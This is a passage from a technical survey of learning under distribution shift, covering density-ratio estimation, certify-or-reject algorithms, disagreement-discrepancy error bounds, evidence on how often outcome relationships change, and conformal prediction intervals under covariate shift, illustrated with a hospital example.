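| Assumption | Evidence without target outcomes | What stays unknown |
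|---|---|---|
| Overlap | How well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs | The density ratio where source inputs are rare |
| Small discrepancy, similar covariance matrices | The same quantities in the two samples | Only the sampling error |
| Class contains f_s | Whether a more flexible model predicts held-out source outcomes better | Whether the class contains f_t |
| Small joint error | The smallest source error, which is a lower limit | Any upper limit |
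| Smooth f_0 | Outcomes of neighbouring source patients | The slope of f_0 where the source has no patients |
| Equal mean functions | None | The size and direction of any change |

The classifier in the first row also estimates the density ratio ρ. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the correct probability that an input x comes from the target is π(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so ρ = π/(1 − π). In the rare region of the two-region example, π is 0.83 and ρ is 5. The estimate is least reliable where overlap is poor, because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01 but imply ratios of 99 and 999. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, point out that theoretical work often assumes the true ratio is known and so leaves out this error.

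A sample can reveal poor overlap more easily than it can prove good overlap, because no finite sample can show that B is finite. If a region holds 10% of target patients but none of 10,000 source patients, then with 95% confidence its source probability is below 0.0003 and B is at least about 330.

Testing whether the mean functions are equal requires target outcomes, but sometimes only a few. In the two-region example, the ten outcomes per region that were enough to correct f_s would also be enough to detect a change of 0.3.

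### Algorithms that certify or reject

Discrepancies are often hard to compute, and the resulting bound may be too weak to use. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed algorithms that may refuse to predict. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the target sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

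- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

This form of soundness assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect in both domains. If none is, the error bound is a constant times the joint error, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the joint error. The algorithm has to accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, even though the target outcomes may differ from the source outcomes.

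The theory assumes nothing about the target inputs but makes strong assumptions about the source inputs, for instance that they are normal or uniform over all yes-no records. The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of inputs such as x_1²x_2. It rejects if any low-degree moment of the target sample is far from its source value, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the source data. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, any two low-degree polynomials are about equally far apart in both domains. For polynomials of degree 1, the test compares second-moment matrices, as does the discrepancy for linear predictors.

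Requiring a certificate can make learning much slower. For classifiers that predict 1 inside some convex region of a d-dimensional input space, ordinary learning algorithms take roughly 2^√d time for a fixed accuracy when the inputs are normally distributed. Klivans and colleagues prove that any certifying algorithm needs time exponential in d.

Completeness is also a weak requirement, since it covers only the case of no shift. An algorithm can meet both conditions and still reject many harmless shifts. In the two-region example, the share of rare patients rises from 10% to 50%. A moment test with enough data would detect this change and reject the target sample, although the model's target error is only 0.025.

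### Certificates for regression and neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to real-valued outputs. If their algorithm accepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ

√target risk ≤ min over g of √source risk of g + min over g of [√source risk of g + √target risk of g] + ε

where g ranges over the class. The second minimum is a joint error in root form, and it includes the noise.

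The algorithm learns a predictor h by kernel regression. It also constructs a set of features φ from examples of both domains, and uses fresh inputs to compare E_P[φφᵀ] with E_Q[φφᵀ]. It accepts only if the two matrices agree up to a small relative error in every direction, so the eigenvalue ratio C from the discussion of linear predictors has to be close to 1. Let g be the predictor that attains the second minimum. Up to small errors,

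√target risk of h ≤ √target risk of g + √E_Q[(h − g)²]

≤ √target risk of g + √E_P[(h − g)²]

≤ √target risk of g + √source risk of g + √source risk of h

The test justifies the middle step, and the triangle inequality justifies the other two. The test compares only squared distances, so extending the argument to another loss would require the two-sided inequality that strong convexity and smoothness provide.

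The guarantee can be loose even with unlimited data. Suppose covariate shift holds, the class contains f_0, and the noise variance is 0.02 in both domains. Each of the three root risks is then 0.141, so the guarantee bounds the target risk by 0.424² = 0.18. Subtracting the noise variance gives a bound of 0.16 on the target error. An analyst who assumes covariate shift could set g = f_0 and use only the middle step, which bounds the target error by roughly the source error. The looser guarantee also allows for a change in the mean function.

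Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the source inputs are bounded or have light tails, and that some moment of the target outcomes higher than the second is bounded. They prove that a condition like the one on the outcomes is necessary. Without it, a group of target patients too rare to appear in the sample could have outcomes large enough to dominate the squared error.

For bounded inputs and networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and in 1/ε. For deeper networks with general activations, the running time includes a factor of about 2^(k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε), where k is the width of the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers of weights. With k = 10, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, this factor exceeds 2^1200 before constants are included, so the method is not yet practical for networks of this kind.

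### How tight a bound is on real networks

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, gave up some certainty to obtain a bound that is useful for deep image classifiers. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement rate on target inputs minus their disagreement rate on source inputs. If the second classifier is the true labelling, the first classifier's target error equals its source error plus this discrepancy.

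The true labelling is unknown in the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the model on source inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on target inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic + √((n + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2n n_Q))

provided that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling. They argue that this is plausible because nobody chooses the true labels to make the model fail. But they also point out that the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so verifying it in a new target would take target labels.

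The ordinary discrepancy is larger because it varies both predictors, whereas here the model is fixed. The same idea works for squared loss. In the two-region example, suppose the model predicts 0.5 in the rare region. A critic with values between 0 and 1 can differ from it by at most 0.5 there, so the discrepancy is 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1 instead of 0.4. The bound falls from 0.413 to 0.113, compared with a true target error of 0.025.

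Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with δ = 0.01. The critic was a linear function of either the network's internal features or its final outputs. The table shows the mean gap between predicted and true accuracy in percentage points, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted. It separately lists results for networks with domain-adversarial training, which aligns source and target features. The last row shows results for a comparison method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence.

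| Method | Gap, other networks | Held, other networks | Gap, domain-adversarial | Held, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on outputs | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on outputs, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |

The confidence method came closer on average for the other networks, but it was too optimistic in 70% of cases. Part of the critic's gap comes from small samples. Some targets had only 68 test images, for which the sampling term alone is about 0.19.

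The bound on outputs failed in a quarter of the domain-adversarial cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. Aligned features make it hard for the critic to agree with the model in one domain and disagree with it in the other.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightened the bound by discouraging the critic from disagreeing with the model where the domains overlap. For networks without domain-adversarial training, the mean gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of cases in which the bound held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. The theorem assumes that, within the overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to the target error than to the source error. This assumption can fail under pure covariate shift. If rare patients make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, a classifier that is wrong for 1% of common patients and 4% of rare ones has an error of 1.3% in the source and 2.5%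 in the target. If both groups count as overlap, the new bound is 1.3% plus the sampling term.

The loss used to train the critic is a further problem. A count of disagreements has no useful gradient, so Rosenfeld and Garg replaced it with a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimising this loss can fail to find the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The ideal critic disagrees with the model wherever the density ratio exceeds 1. With ten classes, a critic that minimises the smooth loss disagrees only where the ratio exceeds 1.8, so it can miss part of the discrepancy and the bound can be too low.

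Marchant and colleagues proposed a loss without this defect and repeated the experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. Their loss gave a larger discrepancy than the original in almost 80% of them. It also made the error bounds more reliable, but for small δ the bounds from both losses still failed more often than δ allows. So a nominal 99% guarantee may hold less than 99% of the time, even on the kinds of data for which researchers developed the method.

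The critic can also test for harmful shift. In an experiment on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, Marchant and colleagues measured how often the test ranked a shifted sample above an unshifted one. With ten unlabelled target patients, the new loss raised the rate from 82% to 91%. With 50, the rate was above 99% for both losses.

### How often the mean function changes

Covariate shift is the main assumption of the reweighting and minimax results, so it matters how often it holds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied tabular data from the US census and from traffic and taxi records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. They found 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these pairs, they attributed over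 half of the loss to a change in the outcomes given the inputs. (In their introduction, they say that 80% of the pairs were primarily of this kind.)

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed outcomes given inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
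| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

The shares come from a decomposition that Namkoong explains in more detail in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. Outcomes can be compared only at inputs that occur in both domains, so the method constructs a shared input distribution with density proportional to pq/(p + q). It then moves from source to target in three steps: from the source inputs to the shared inputs, from source outcomes to target outcomes on the shared inputs, and from the shared inputs to the target inputs. The second step measures the change in outcomes given inputs.

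These shares are rough because they depend on where the comparison takes place. In the two-region model, the error rises from 0.013 to 0.13 when the mean function in the rare region goes up by 0.3. The shared distribution gives the rare region a weight of 21%, and the three steps add 0.003, 0.043 and 0.071, so the decomposition attributes 37% of the increase to the change in the mean function. But without that change the error would have risen only to 0.025, so by that comparison the change accounts for 90% of the increase. If the mean function had changed in the common region instead, the decomposition could have overstated its role. The sample of pairs is also selective, since Liu and colleagues counted only large losses.

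They attribute the pattern to missing variables. The model for California left out how well people speak English, which matters differently for income in Puerto Rico. Adding this variable reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Whether covariate shift holds thus depends partly on which variables the analyst records. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and extends the tests to 7,650 transfers between places in three census tasks.

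If large input shifts tended to come with large changes in the mean function, unlabelled inputs would give some indication of the size of the mismatch. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) investigates whether covariate shift is predictive in this way when researchers generalise estimated effects to new populations. To use such a pattern here, an analyst would need outcome data from earlier hospitals to estimate how the two kinds of shift relate, and would have to assume that the new hospital follows the same pattern.

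Most of this evidence concerns classification. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, for example, contains 15 tasks, all with yes-no outcomes. Classification results do not carry over directly to regression, because the best yes-no prediction can stay the same when the mean outcome changes. If the probability of an outcome falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the best prediction is still yes, but the mean functions differ by a squared distance of 0.09. Liu and colleagues found that in several older benchmarks, a classifier trained on the source did almost as well in the target as the best classifier for the target. They took this as a sign that the relationship between inputs and outcomes had largely stayed the same, but a change like the one above could produce the same result.

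### Prediction intervals under covariate shift

An analyst who cannot obtain a useful bound on the mean error may still be able to guarantee that most outcomes fall within a stated interval. Conformal prediction does this for any model f, however poor. The analyst computes the residual sizes |y_i − f(x_i)| for held-out source patients, finds the value w that only 10% of them exceed, and predicts f(x) ± w. With a small correction for sample size, the interval contains the outcome of a new source patient with probability at least 90%.

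Covariate shift can break this guarantee. Suppose residuals are spread evenly within ±1 day in the common region and within ±4 days in the rare one. On source data w is 0.97 days, but the interval covers only 61% of target patients. Weighting the residuals by the density ratio raises w to 3.2 days and restores 90% coverage on average across target patients. The interval then covers all target patients in the common region and 80% of those in the rare one.

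The weighted method requires the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, not only the mean, to be the same in both domains. If patients in the rare region stay two days longer at the second hospital, coverage drops to 82.5%.

The density ratio is again the practical difficulty. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, describe how earlier methods first assumed a known ratio and later estimated it. Some are doubly robust, with a coverage error bounded by the product of the errors in the ratio and in the estimated quantiles of the residuals. Joshi and colleagues avoid estimating the ratio separately. They let the interval's half-width be a function h(x), write S for the residual size, and choose h and a number β to minimise

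E_P[quantile loss of h(X) for S] + λ(β² E_P[h²] − 2β E_Q[h])

As in the least-squares method for estimating the density ratio, the penalty equals λE_P[(βh − ρ)²] minus a constant, so it pulls h towards a multiple of ρ. Suppose that h can be any function in a linear class that contains ρ. With unlimited data, setting the derivatives to zero gives, for intended coverage 1 − α,

target coverage = 1 − α + 2λβ E_P[(βh − ρ)²]

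β is positive whenever the average half-width in the target is positive, so coverage is never below the intended level. Joshi and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds up to a small error with finite samples. In their experiments, which included a regression task on crime rates, the method outperformed earlier ones on data with many inputs.

A coverage guarantee gives only a weak bound on the mean squared error. If outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1 and an interval of ±0.2 around the prediction covers the outcome for 90% of target patients, the target risk is at most 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.136. The other 10% of patients account for 0.1 of that bound, because their errors could be as large as 1.
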